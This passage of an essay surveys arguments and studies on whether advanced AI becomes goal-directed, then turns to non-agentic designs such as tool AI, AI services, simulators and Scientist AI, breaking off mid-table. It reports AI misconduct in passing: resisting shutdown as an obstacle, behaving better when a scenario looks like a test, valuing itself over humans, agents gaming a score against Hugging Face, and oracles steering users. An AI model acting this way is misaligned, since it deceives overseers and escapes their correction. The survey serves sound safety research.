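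John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, raised the more substantial difficulty that a system with incomplete preferences can miss out on gains even if nobody can money-pump it. He had once defended such preferences with the example of a system that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, but he changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*. Suppose the system has mushroom pizza, and anyone with anchovy pizza will later have the chance to swap it for pepperoni, which the system prefers to mushroom. It refuses the anchovy, so it never gets the pepperoni. It would do better to commit in advance to accepting anchovy, and enough commitments like this would complete its preferences.

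Thornley answered in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the system only loses out because it considers one trade at a time. If it looks ahead, it can accept the anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without developing a general preference for anchovy over mushroom. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that the system can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, accepting the anchovy means a 50% chance of pepperoni and a 50% chance of anchovy. The system can compare that lottery with mushroom and choose whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

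Thornley seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but he concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferential gaps. If an agent prefers x to y, it has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it might lead the agent to choose y later. But if it has a gap between x and y, coming to prefer x wouldn't lead it to do anything it now objects to. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that people can shut down. A commenter also pointed out that his rule seems to fill in the gaps as the agent makes more choices. Thornley agreed, but said that filling them all could take a very long time or never happen.

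How much Wentworth's point matters depends on what we expect from capable systems. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker representing Wentworth argues that many real systems can avoid money pumps, but far fewer take every certain gain. A market, for example, may be impossible to money-pump and still miss gains that a single agent would take.

Bales treats a preference as just a disposition to choose, so he suspects that Thornley is wrong about completeness when the aim is to predict behaviour. He doesn't argue the point in detail.

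### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Bales considers AI that can do roughly what people can across science, business and politics. He argues that such systems probably wouldn't remove all their inconsistencies, even if each one made some sure loss possible.

He first notes that nobody has a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller. This may be strange, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it isn't taking a sure loss. An AI that considered the disaster infinitely bad might well behave this way.

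He also thinks that avoiding money pumps brings smaller benefits than one might expect. A money pump usually requires a trader who knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Such a trader could probably take the system's money more easily in other ways. Coherent preferences don't protect anyone against fraud, better-informed investors or states that threaten to use force.

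Making a system more coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Perfect coherence would take an unmanageable amount of computation if the system considered the world in much detail, although an approximation might be enough.

An AI that helps design its successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the AI prefers parkas to raincoats, raincoats to fleeces, and fleeces to parkas. A coherent successor has to lack one of those preferences. If the successor instead prefers parkas to fleeces, it will pay to swap fleeces for parkas, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse.

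Some successful organisations are already incoherent in this way. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three suppliers, the majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each director's own ranking is consistent. Presumably this does little harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Intelligence may not do much to make agents coherent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because simple preferences are easier to keep consistent. We therefore need to measure how coherent language models are, because we can't infer it from how capable they are.

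Bales still expects some pressure towards coherence, especially in situations that an AI often encounters or where people are likely to exploit it. A buying system might become very consistent about the price of parkas, which it trades every day, but remain inconsistent about things nobody offers it.

### A reason for consistency or a reason for agency

The part of the argument that survives is a reason to expect existing agents to become more consistent, but it gives little reason to expect agency in the first place. A program that only forecasts demand for coats, for example, has no money to lose and, as far as anyone can tell, no preferences to correct. If its daily forecasts didn't add up to its weekly forecast, fixing the inconsistency would make it a better forecaster, but it wouldn't make it an agent.

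Training can make a system better at achieving an outcome in the world if developers score it on that outcome. Suppose they score a system on its profit after a simulated year. Paying to trade in circles lowers the score, so training will tend to eliminate such trades. Coherence explains why training would remove this waste, but training would push the system towards profit only because the developers chose to score profit.

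Coherent systems can also differ in how broad their goals are. Bales's example of a broad goal is a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A system with that goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. A system whose only goal concerns this week's coats could be just as coherent. For this reason, Bales suggests that it may be more useful to find out what goals AI systems are likely to have than whether they fit the expected utility model.

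The pressure toward coherence could still matter a great deal, because firms are already building agents for commercial reasons. Those agents start with something like preferences, and may pursue them more effectively as they become more consistent. But this needn't make them harder to control, since a perfectly coherent system could give top priority to stopping when the firm tells it to.

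## Whether training for long tasks produces goals

Another argument for expecting AI systems to pursue goals is based on the work developers now train them to do. A system that runs a supply chain for a year has to deal with closed ports, bankrupt suppliers and freak heatwaves. According to this argument, no system could do that reliably without something very like a goal.

### Wanting in the behavioural sense

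Some people noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted agentic AI would change their minds. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and that these two facts were more or less the same.

"Want" describes only behaviour here. A system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that got rid of the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word in the same way and leaves open whether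 such a system would have feelings.

Long tasks seem to require a system that pursues a goal, because nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. Suppose a company is shipping coats, and each day its supply chain can go one of three ways. After 30 days there are about 206 trillion possible histories, and a complete plan would need an instruction for every one. It is far easier to build a system that looks at what has happened and works out what to do next. The system also has to keep aiming at the same result, because the coats would never arrive if it took up a new aim whenever a port closed.

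Soares considers the connection almost tautological, which makes it hard to deny. But if wanting to finish a task just means being able to finish it despite obstacles, then saying that a system wants to finish adds nothing to saying that it can. The argument becomes informative when it predicts behaviour outside the task. Soares predicts that a system good enough at removing obstacles will eventually treat the people trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

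### How training could select for steering

Reinforcement learning favours whatever leads to high scores. Suppose one version of a model gets past each obstacle 90% of the time, and another version 99% of the time. The second version has only a small advantage on a task with one obstacle, but on a task with 30 independent obstacles it succeeds 74% of the time and the first version 4%. Long tasks therefore reward recovery from setbacks much more strongly than short ones do. Training will strengthen whatever in the model produces that recovery, such as checking whether the last step worked and trying another way if it didn't.

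Much of this would carry over from one task to another. A model trained on thousands of different tasks probably does better with a general method for getting around obstacles than with a separate trick for each. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, another supplement to the book, describes a fictional AI called Sable that learned in training to always probe the boundaries of a problem, never waste a scarce resource, and pursue knowledge and skill. Training might produce these tendencies without any developer asking for them, since they help with almost everything.

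Ngo doubts that his six traits of goal-directedness, described earlier, come automatically with intelligence. He thinks training has to select for these abilities, so a model trained mainly to answer questions might one day answer ones that no human can and still have none of the traits. But he also expects complex environments to reward long-term planning. He expects economic pressure to favour the training methods that produce the most agentic systems, and training on long tasks is one such method.

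### How a learned goal can differ from the trained one

Even if training gives a model a goal, it may not be the goal that developers scored. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a search through possible versions of a model for one that scores well. The search may find a model that itself searches through possible plans for the one that does best on some objective it represents internally. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser. The model's internal objective can differ from the one developers scored, because the score depends only on results. If two objectives lead to the same results on every training task, training cannot select for the right one.

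For example, developers might score a buying system on its profit in simulated years that all have cold winters. A system that aims at profit and one that aims to keep shops fully stocked would then score equally well. In the first warm winter, the second system would go on ordering coats that nobody buys. It would be just as good as before at finding ships and factories, but it would use that skill to keep shops stocked even at a loss.

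In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game, rewarding it for getting a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often skipped it and ran skilfully to the end. It had apparently learned to get to the end rather than to get the coin.

Soares's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. These wants served reproduction fairly well until people invented birth control. Soares says he offers even less argument for this part of his case than for the link between long tasks and wanting.

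Training may be more like animal breeding than evolution, because developers can inspect the results and train the model again. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks careful breeding for friendliness might keep working until the creatures being bred were far more capable than present-day humans. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and in the blackmail experiments Claude behaved much better when it classified the scenario as a test.

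Training on narrow, short tasks may also produce a broad, long-lasting goal. Ngo expects some goals to generalise in this way, because developers can't train a system on decades of running a company and will want it to apply what it learned from shorter tasks. For example, a system that developers always rewarded for accumulating stock in a simulation might come to aim at accumulating as much as possible anywhere.

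### Steering that stops with the task

Christiano's main objection, in the comments on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, is that a system can be very good at achieving X without wanting X in any worrying sense. If a user asks how to achieve X, the system finds a way around the obstacles, and it does the same for Y if the user asks about Y next. The user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. The arguments for danger depend on people being unable to do this, so Christiano thinks Soares switches between two meanings of "want".

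Chess engines illustrate the difference. An engine steers the game towards checkmate very reliably, whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing to stop the opponent from knocking over the board, because it does not model the physical board. One of Soares's defenders replied to Christiano that we should separate whether a system wants things from whether people can see and control what it wants. That seems the clearest way to put it, though it means accepting that ability at long tasks does not by itself make a system uncontrollable.

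Many short-term judgements might also add up to the pursuit of a distant goal. Another commenter imagined an AI with an objective six months away and a person who rates how promising each hour of its work seems. Six months of full-time work would give developers about a thousand ratings, compared with one score for the final result. An AI that learned from these ratings would be more likely to aim for what looks good to the reviewer than to pursue the objective by any means. The AI and its reviewers together might still reach the objective, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan while most of its staff are thinking about this week.

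But reviewers make mistakes. If scoring results produces better supply chains than scoring steps, firms will be tempted to score results, at least for tasks short enough that the results don't take months to arrive. The same commenter acknowledged this efficiency concern.

A language model might also steer toward goals because, as Gwern suggested, it has learned from text to imitate people who do. In that case, most of its persistence comes from human writing and from how engineers connected it to its tools, and both are fairly easy to inspect. The commenter who made this case added that it could stop being reassuring under heavy reinforcement learning, because the model's power would then come mainly from training on results. Developers have used more reinforcement learning since 2023, which weakens the objection.

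### What METR's task horizons measure

If Soares is right, wanting should grow as AI systems become able to finish longer tasks. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It does not directly measure how long the model itself runs.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its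 current tasks.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, that would take a little under two years, but nobody knows whether the trend will continue for that long. Even if it does, a model that finishes half of its year-long tasks would still be a poor choice to run a supply chain unsupervised.

These figures show that models now finish tasks far longer than those they failed at in 2023, so if models still don't want things, an inability to do such tasks no longer explains why. The figures don't show whether models want things, because METR scores whether a model completes the task it was given, and a system whose aim ends with the task could do as well as one whose aim extends beyond it.

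Some evidence suggests that long tasks depend on the abilities Soares has in mind. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems. This supports Soares's claim that adapting to obstacles and finishing complicated work go together, but only weakly, because the results are preliminary and better models tend to do better at most things.

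### Whether models do their best

A model that strongly pursued its assigned goal would presumably use all its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using tasks with toy blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. Averaging nine readings would cut the typical error to about 3%, so a model strongly pursuing the goal had good reason to keep measuring.

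Everitt and colleagues first tested the parts of the job separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate a block's height. From this they calculated how well it would do on the whole job if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

- GD is the model's goal-directedness.
- R is how well it actually does on average.
- R₀ is how well random choices would do.
- R* is how well it would do with full use of its abilities.

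Two blocks picked at random from five, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over chance and scores 0.75. A model that measures less accurately can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its ability allows. This is an advantage over MEG, the measure described earlier, which tends to give more capable systems higher scores.

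Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every task 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. None was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

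The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, including one in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. That suggests goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model, distinct from skill at the task. The low scores are evidence against the idea that the models of early 2025 strongly wanted what people asked of them. They are weaker evidence about the systems of 2026, which developers have trained on much longer tasks.

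The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block nine times. A low score could therefore mean either that the model has no strong goals or that it is pursuing a different goal.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each option.

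They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When utilities like these fit the answers well, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

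Larger models fitted better. They were more decisive, and they less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, under 1% of sets of three outcomes formed such a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that some are disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

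The consistency is evidence against the view that models only produce a jumble of opinions. It is much less clear whether the models' preferences are values that guide their actions. A model trained on a wide range of text could rank a peace treaty above a flood because nearly everyone who writes about them does, without being disposed to work for peace.

The format of the questions may also create some of the order. A model had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for "neither is better", and a forced answer can hide the preferential gaps that Thornley says an agent may have. Swapping the order of the options can also make a model look indifferent when the outcomes had no effect on its answers. If it always answers "A", its choices average 50% for each pair.

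The study gives some support to the claim that training produces preferences nobody assigned. It gives less support to Soares's claim, because answering a question about the world doesn't require sustained action in it.

### Whether failures point in the same direction

When a model fails, it might be pursuing the wrong goal or just blundering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate these by running the same model on the same task many times. They divide its error into two parts:

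Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the intended one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose a system should order 100 coats. In four runs it orders 100, 100, 100 and 104. The average is 101, so the bias is 1 and its square is 1. The runs differ from their average by 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the variance is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 3. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 4, and the incoherent share is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A system that ordered 102 coats every time would have the same total error, but all of it would be bias, as one might expect if the system had learned to aim at 102.

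If the share rises as tasks get longer, then failures on long tasks look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and more like accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The accident may be just as bad as a deliberate meltdown, but an AI that wanted a meltdown would find another way to cause one if its first attempt were blocked.

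The incoherent share of the error can rise even as the bias gets worse. If the squared bias doubles from 1 to 2 on a longer task and the variance is 18, the incoherent share is 90%. The size of the bias therefore matters as well as its share when assessing the risk of wrong goals.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the incoherent share of their error. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

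Larger models did not become consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, the incoherent share fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

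Averaging several attempts reduces the variance but not the bias. In the coat example, averaging three independent runs would cut the variance from 3 to 1 and the incoherent share from 75% to 50%. Averaging is harder with real-world actions than with exam answers, because an agent that has already signed a contract can't average it with two others.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this measure has little to do with whether a system pursues goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it would hardly ever go wrong. According to the critique, the results on model size are also mixed, and lean towards larger models being more coherent. In the comments, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for the measure and suggested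 "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended the finding on task length as "extremely robust", and argued that if such a nearly perfect model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would at least differ from run to run.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests a more mundane explanation for why long attempts vary more than short ones. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain can justify several. The extra variation would then come from the nature of the questions, whatever the model was like inside.

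The result is also hard to use against Soares because his claim concerns systems that can finish long tasks, and he would expect a system that can't to lose track of the task. Hägele and colleagues tested the same models on longer and harder tasks, so their result fits his view as well as it fits theirs. A better test would check whether a model's few failures on tasks well within its abilities had a common direction.

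Varied results can also hide a common aim. A system that always tries to enlarge its budget might forge a signature in one run and delay an invoice in another. If researchers scored it only on how many coats arrived, these runs would look like noise. Hägele and colleagues also assume that the tasks rewarded the right thing. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought a passing score by means nobody had approved, so they look more like a case of this bias than like a system distracted by reading poetry.

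### Persistence within a task and beyond it

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how firmly an agent holds to its goal when researchers change its surroundings. Changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect, and the agent did well when it had to achieve an intermediate goal first. This is the steering that Soares describes. But the agent was also sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals, which fits better with the view that a model responds to whatever its input suggests it should do.

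Soares and his critics disagree most about how an AI system would behave after finishing a long task. One critic predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with plenty of foreshadowing, without any general goal that carries over between situations. Researchers could test this directly by letting an agent finish a long task and then assigning it something unrelated. For example, an agent that had spent a season ordering coats might move to payroll, where it would still have access to the coat budget but no reason to use it. If it moved money back into coats, that would be good evidence that training had given it a goal of its own. If it left the budget alone, and continued to do so across many changes of assignment, Christiano's account would be more plausible.

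## Transformative AI without agents

If Christiano is right that an AI system's aims can end with its task, AI could transform society without any AI system having broad, lasting goals. Some of these systems could still be agents. A program that plans a week of deliveries and then stops may well be one, but its goal gives it no reason to take over the supply chain. Long-term goals would stay with people and their organisations. Several proposed designs might work this way, though each could become agentic in a different way.

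### Tools and oracles

Karnofsky's tool AI differs from an agent only in the last step, when it displays the best action instead of executing it. Under his definition, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, it also shows the action's likely intermediate outcomes and some other actions that would do well. If a user asks how to prevent human suffering, a tool might propose two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, and leave the user to reject the first.

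In a passage discussed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky gives the example of Google Maps and points out that it has no utility that it seeks to maximise. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could compete on television or list its best answers with a score for each.

A user can easily reject a plan that would kill everyone if the summary includes that fact. But a plan with ten thousand steps could contain a harmful one that the summary leaves out, so the user would have to trust the tool to include everything important.

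In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky treated Karnofsky's proposed tool AI as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about had their own goals, and people hoped to control them by confining them, whereas he didn't think a tool needed any goal.

An oracle only answers questions, but its answers can steer the people who act on them. If it forecasts that a drug trial will fail, investors may pull out, and that may cause the trial to fail. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose only actions are its text. Even if it aims only to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to lead users towards questions with predictable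 answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises the same problem, and adds that an oracle's understanding of "staying inside the box" could change as it learns more about the world.

Developers might remove this incentive by changing how they score answers. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested in 2017 that developers score an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads, so that it gains nothing by influencing readers. This is harder to do with advice, which is useful only if someone takes it.

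Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client accepted it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to develop a compound that would earn it £10 million. An honest report would persuade the company 60% of the time, and a slanted one that plays down the side effects would persuade it 90% of the time.

| Report | Chance of acceptance | Expected result | Result if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
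| Honest | 60% | £6 million | £10 million |
| Slanted | 90% | £9 million | £10 million |

If developers score the expected result, the slanted report scores higher. If they score the result assuming the advice is accepted, both reports score the same, so training doesn't reward the system for slanting its advice.

Drexler's solution works if developers can estimate what the advice would do for a typical client. If they only look at clients who accepted it, the system could raise its score by discouraging clients who would benefit less. Suppose half of all companies would earn £16 million from the advice and half would earn £4 million. The average among companies that accept would be £10 million if they all did, but £16 million if the system worded the advice so that only the first half accepted.

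Drexler also concedes that competition may favour advice that is appealing rather than good. Companies already build systems to hold people's attention, and he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Such a chatbot could change how millions of people spend their days only by replying to them.

### Services that develop other services

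In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) proposes an alternative to a single general agent. He argues that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks, and that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can increasingly take it over. The resulting technology then helps develop the next round, until AI can provide almost any service people want, including the development of new services. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop a new service when someone needs it, and no single system has to have all the skills.

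Each service takes a request, along with the data and resources it needs, and returns a finished piece of work, such as a translation or a turbine blade design. Some services also act in the world, and Drexler allows that some may be agents. But each has a bounded task, so effects outside the task or long after it don't count toward its score.

Drexler thinks people can stay in charge of the research without slowing it down. They would cause delays if they took part in every step, but they can set objectives, judge results and watch for dangerous capabilities without doing so. This may be too optimistic about monitoring. If the services produce fifty new components a day, the people monitoring them must either delay some components to check them or let most through unexamined.

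He also argues that optimising a system for one task removes abilities the task doesn't need, because those abilities use resources. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he wrote in his 2019 report that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. Language models have not developed this way. By 2026 the same model could translate a contract, plan a route and write the software to follow it.

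Developers can still divide a general model into bounded services by giving each copy one task, a few tools and no access to the other copies. Drexler says that a service can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. But instructions and permissions then limit the service, and these are easier to change or evade than a lack of ability.

Drexler expects people to hand fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a defensive missile, to AI and to keep the strategic ones. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and strategic decisions usually leave time to choose among them. When time is short, a leader can scan the options and pick one on instinct. That leader keeps the authority to decide, but may have little influence over what happens if AI wrote every option. A later section discusses how people could lose influence this way even if no AI system is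 an agent.

### From a hypothesis to an approved medicine

In a case study on biomedical research, Drexler responds to a scenario in which someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer and it steals resources or kidnaps people to experiment on. He argues that curing cancer involves many tasks that need different kinds of expertise, and that different systems could provide each kind. The table gives a simplified example of how the work of developing a single drug could be divided this way.

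| Stage | What AI services could do | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Read the literature and rank the proteins that a drug might block | A company or funder chooses the disease and the budget |
| Compound | Design molecules, predict their effects and run a robotic laboratory | A chemist or an agent chooses what to make and test next |
| Animal studies | Plan the studies and look for signs of poisoning | Reviewers permit the studies, and scientists judge whether to continue |
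| First human trials | Draft the protocol and estimate a safe dose | A regulator and an ethics committee permit the trial, and each volunteer consents |
| Larger trials | Find suitable patients and analyse the results | The company pays, doctors treat the patients, and independent experts can recommend stopping |
| Approval | Assemble the evidence and answer questions about it | The regulator weighs the benefits against the risks |
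| Use | Advise doctors and watch for rare side effects | Doctors and patients choose the drug, and the regulator can withdraw it |

People make the decisions at most of these stages because someone has to take responsibility for the risk to patients. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight of clinical work and of experiments on living subjects. He treats that oversight as part of the task and suggests that AI could improve it by describing how a proposal would affect people.

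Drug developers are most likely to use an agent to search for a compound, because this stage requires thousands of small choices and doesn't involve patients. A laboratory might let a system choose experiments within a budget, a list of permitted reactions and a deadline. The system would plan and adapt, but it wouldn't need the goal of getting the drug to pharmacies.

In this example, broad agency is harder to avoid in coordinating the whole programme, which may take ten years, than in the science. A service that reports on delays each month has a task that ends each month, but one with a standing instruction to get the drug approved has a goal that lasts a decade. The second service would also have reasons to select healthier patients for the trials, or to present the evidence in whatever way was most likely to persuade the regulator. Companies already have this goal, and some have hidden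 unfavourable trial results.

If a company's managers handle the coordination, AI can do most of the intellectual work without any long-term goal. Using AI this way on thousands of diseases, and on energy and materials, could plausibly change society on the scale that Karnofsky's definition requires.

### Language models as simulators

Drexler's services might nearly all run on language models, so it matters what kind of system a language model is. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that the older categories of tool, oracle, genie and sovereign fit these models poorly. A language model takes in text and predicts likely continuations, and janus argued that repeating this prediction amounts to running a kind of simulation.

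The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person planning a trip but don't plan anything themselves. Likewise, a model can continue a weather report or the diary of an ambitious chemist. The chemist may have goals and plans, but the model simulating her has neither. The same model can simulate an oracle in one text and a sovereign in another.

This view also bears on whether a system that makes predictions will try to control what it predicts. During a model's initial training, the text already exists, and a prediction about the second half of a newspaper article doesn't change what the journalist wrote. The model never has to continue its own output, so training doesn't reward it for steering a text towards an ending that is easy to predict. The incentive that Genewein and colleagues describe would therefore be much weaker for a model with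 only this training than for one that developers score on its effect on later events.

Reinforcement learning weakens the analogy, because the model's output then affects what happens next and its score. Developers also train a model to play one fairly consistent character, the helpful assistant, in millions of conversations. If training gave that character a lasting goal, the goal could reappear in all those conversations.

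Agency can also return without further training. A user might ask a model to write as a chemist who will do anything to get her drug approved, and then connect the model to a laboratory's email and ordering system. If the software carries out whatever the chemist decides, it makes little practical difference that the goal is the character's rather than the model's. The simulator view gives good reason to think a powerful predictor needn't be an agent, but little reason to expect that people will use it only to predict.

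### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers build a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Users would give it observations and a question. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the observations, and another would use those theories to answer the question. The system would then return an explanation and a probability, and people would decide what to do with them.

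Suppose a tumour shrank after treatment with a new compound. The system gives a 70% probability to the theory that the compound blocks an enzyme, which implies an 80% chance that the next tumour will shrink too. It gives 30% to the theory that somebody contaminated the sample, which implies a 10% chance. Its answer combines them:

P(shrinks) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

A system that adopted the likelier theory and ignored the other would answer 80%, and would be overconfident.

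Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write rather than imitate it. If a company reports that a compound is safe, an ordinary language model might repeat the claim because such reports usually continue that way. Scientist AI should estimate how likely the compound is to be safe, given that the company has money at stake.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This could make agents safer, but it assumes that agents already exist.

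Agency would most naturally return through the choice of experiments. A person could ask the system which test would best distinguish the enzyme theory from the contamination theory, and then decide whether to run it. But if a robotic laboratory automatically runs whatever the system recommends, the system and the laboratory together are choosing actions for the information they will yield. Genewein and colleagues discuss agents built to do this, and suggest that they would avoid irreversible changes and tend to cooperate, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. They would still be agents, though, and might always seek more laboratories.

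Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still treated Scientist AI as a proposal. They discussed it alongside "myopic" AI, which would optimise only for short-term rewards and so might have less reason to acquire resources or preserve itself.

### Dividing an agent into parts

Another proposal, which builds on Drexler's work, accepts that useful AI needs everything an agent has: goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. But it divides these among separate systems. People already divide them in this way. A doctor who prescribes home treatment supplies the diagnosis and the plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills. The executor of a will plans and acts to achieve the goals of someone who has died.

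In a drug programme, people could set the goal and a budget. One system would use these to write a plan, but would have no access to the laboratory or other means of carrying it out. A second would check the plan for harmful consequences, and a third would run the experiments that people approved, without being able to change the goal.

This requires a system that can plan for a goal without having a goal of its own. People can do that to some extent, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob the house. But the homeowner has other goals, and the system might too. If training it to be a strong, general planner also gave it a goal, it could favour plans that served that goal, for example by recommending more computing power for itself whatever disease it was asked about.

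Dividing an agent also has drawbacks. Each system has to pass information to the others, and some of it may get lost when a laboratory's findings reach the planner as a two-page summary. The parts can still act as one agent when connected, as with the four systems that Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive. But people have a better chance to intervene, because they can read and change a written goal, or replace the planner without replacing everything else.

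### Whether a collection can be one agent

Drexler rejects the assumption that many capable services will together form one agent that maximises something. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and rational agents often reach outcomes that are worse for all of them than another available outcome. People may also want to give services opposing tasks, such as proposing a drug and looking for reasons to reject it. Finally, a client can choose between competing services, which wouldn't be possible if they were a single agent.

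List and fellow philosopher Philip Pettit draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of combining views. Suppose a panel of three must approve a drug if it both works and is safe, and reject it otherwise.

| Reviewer | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
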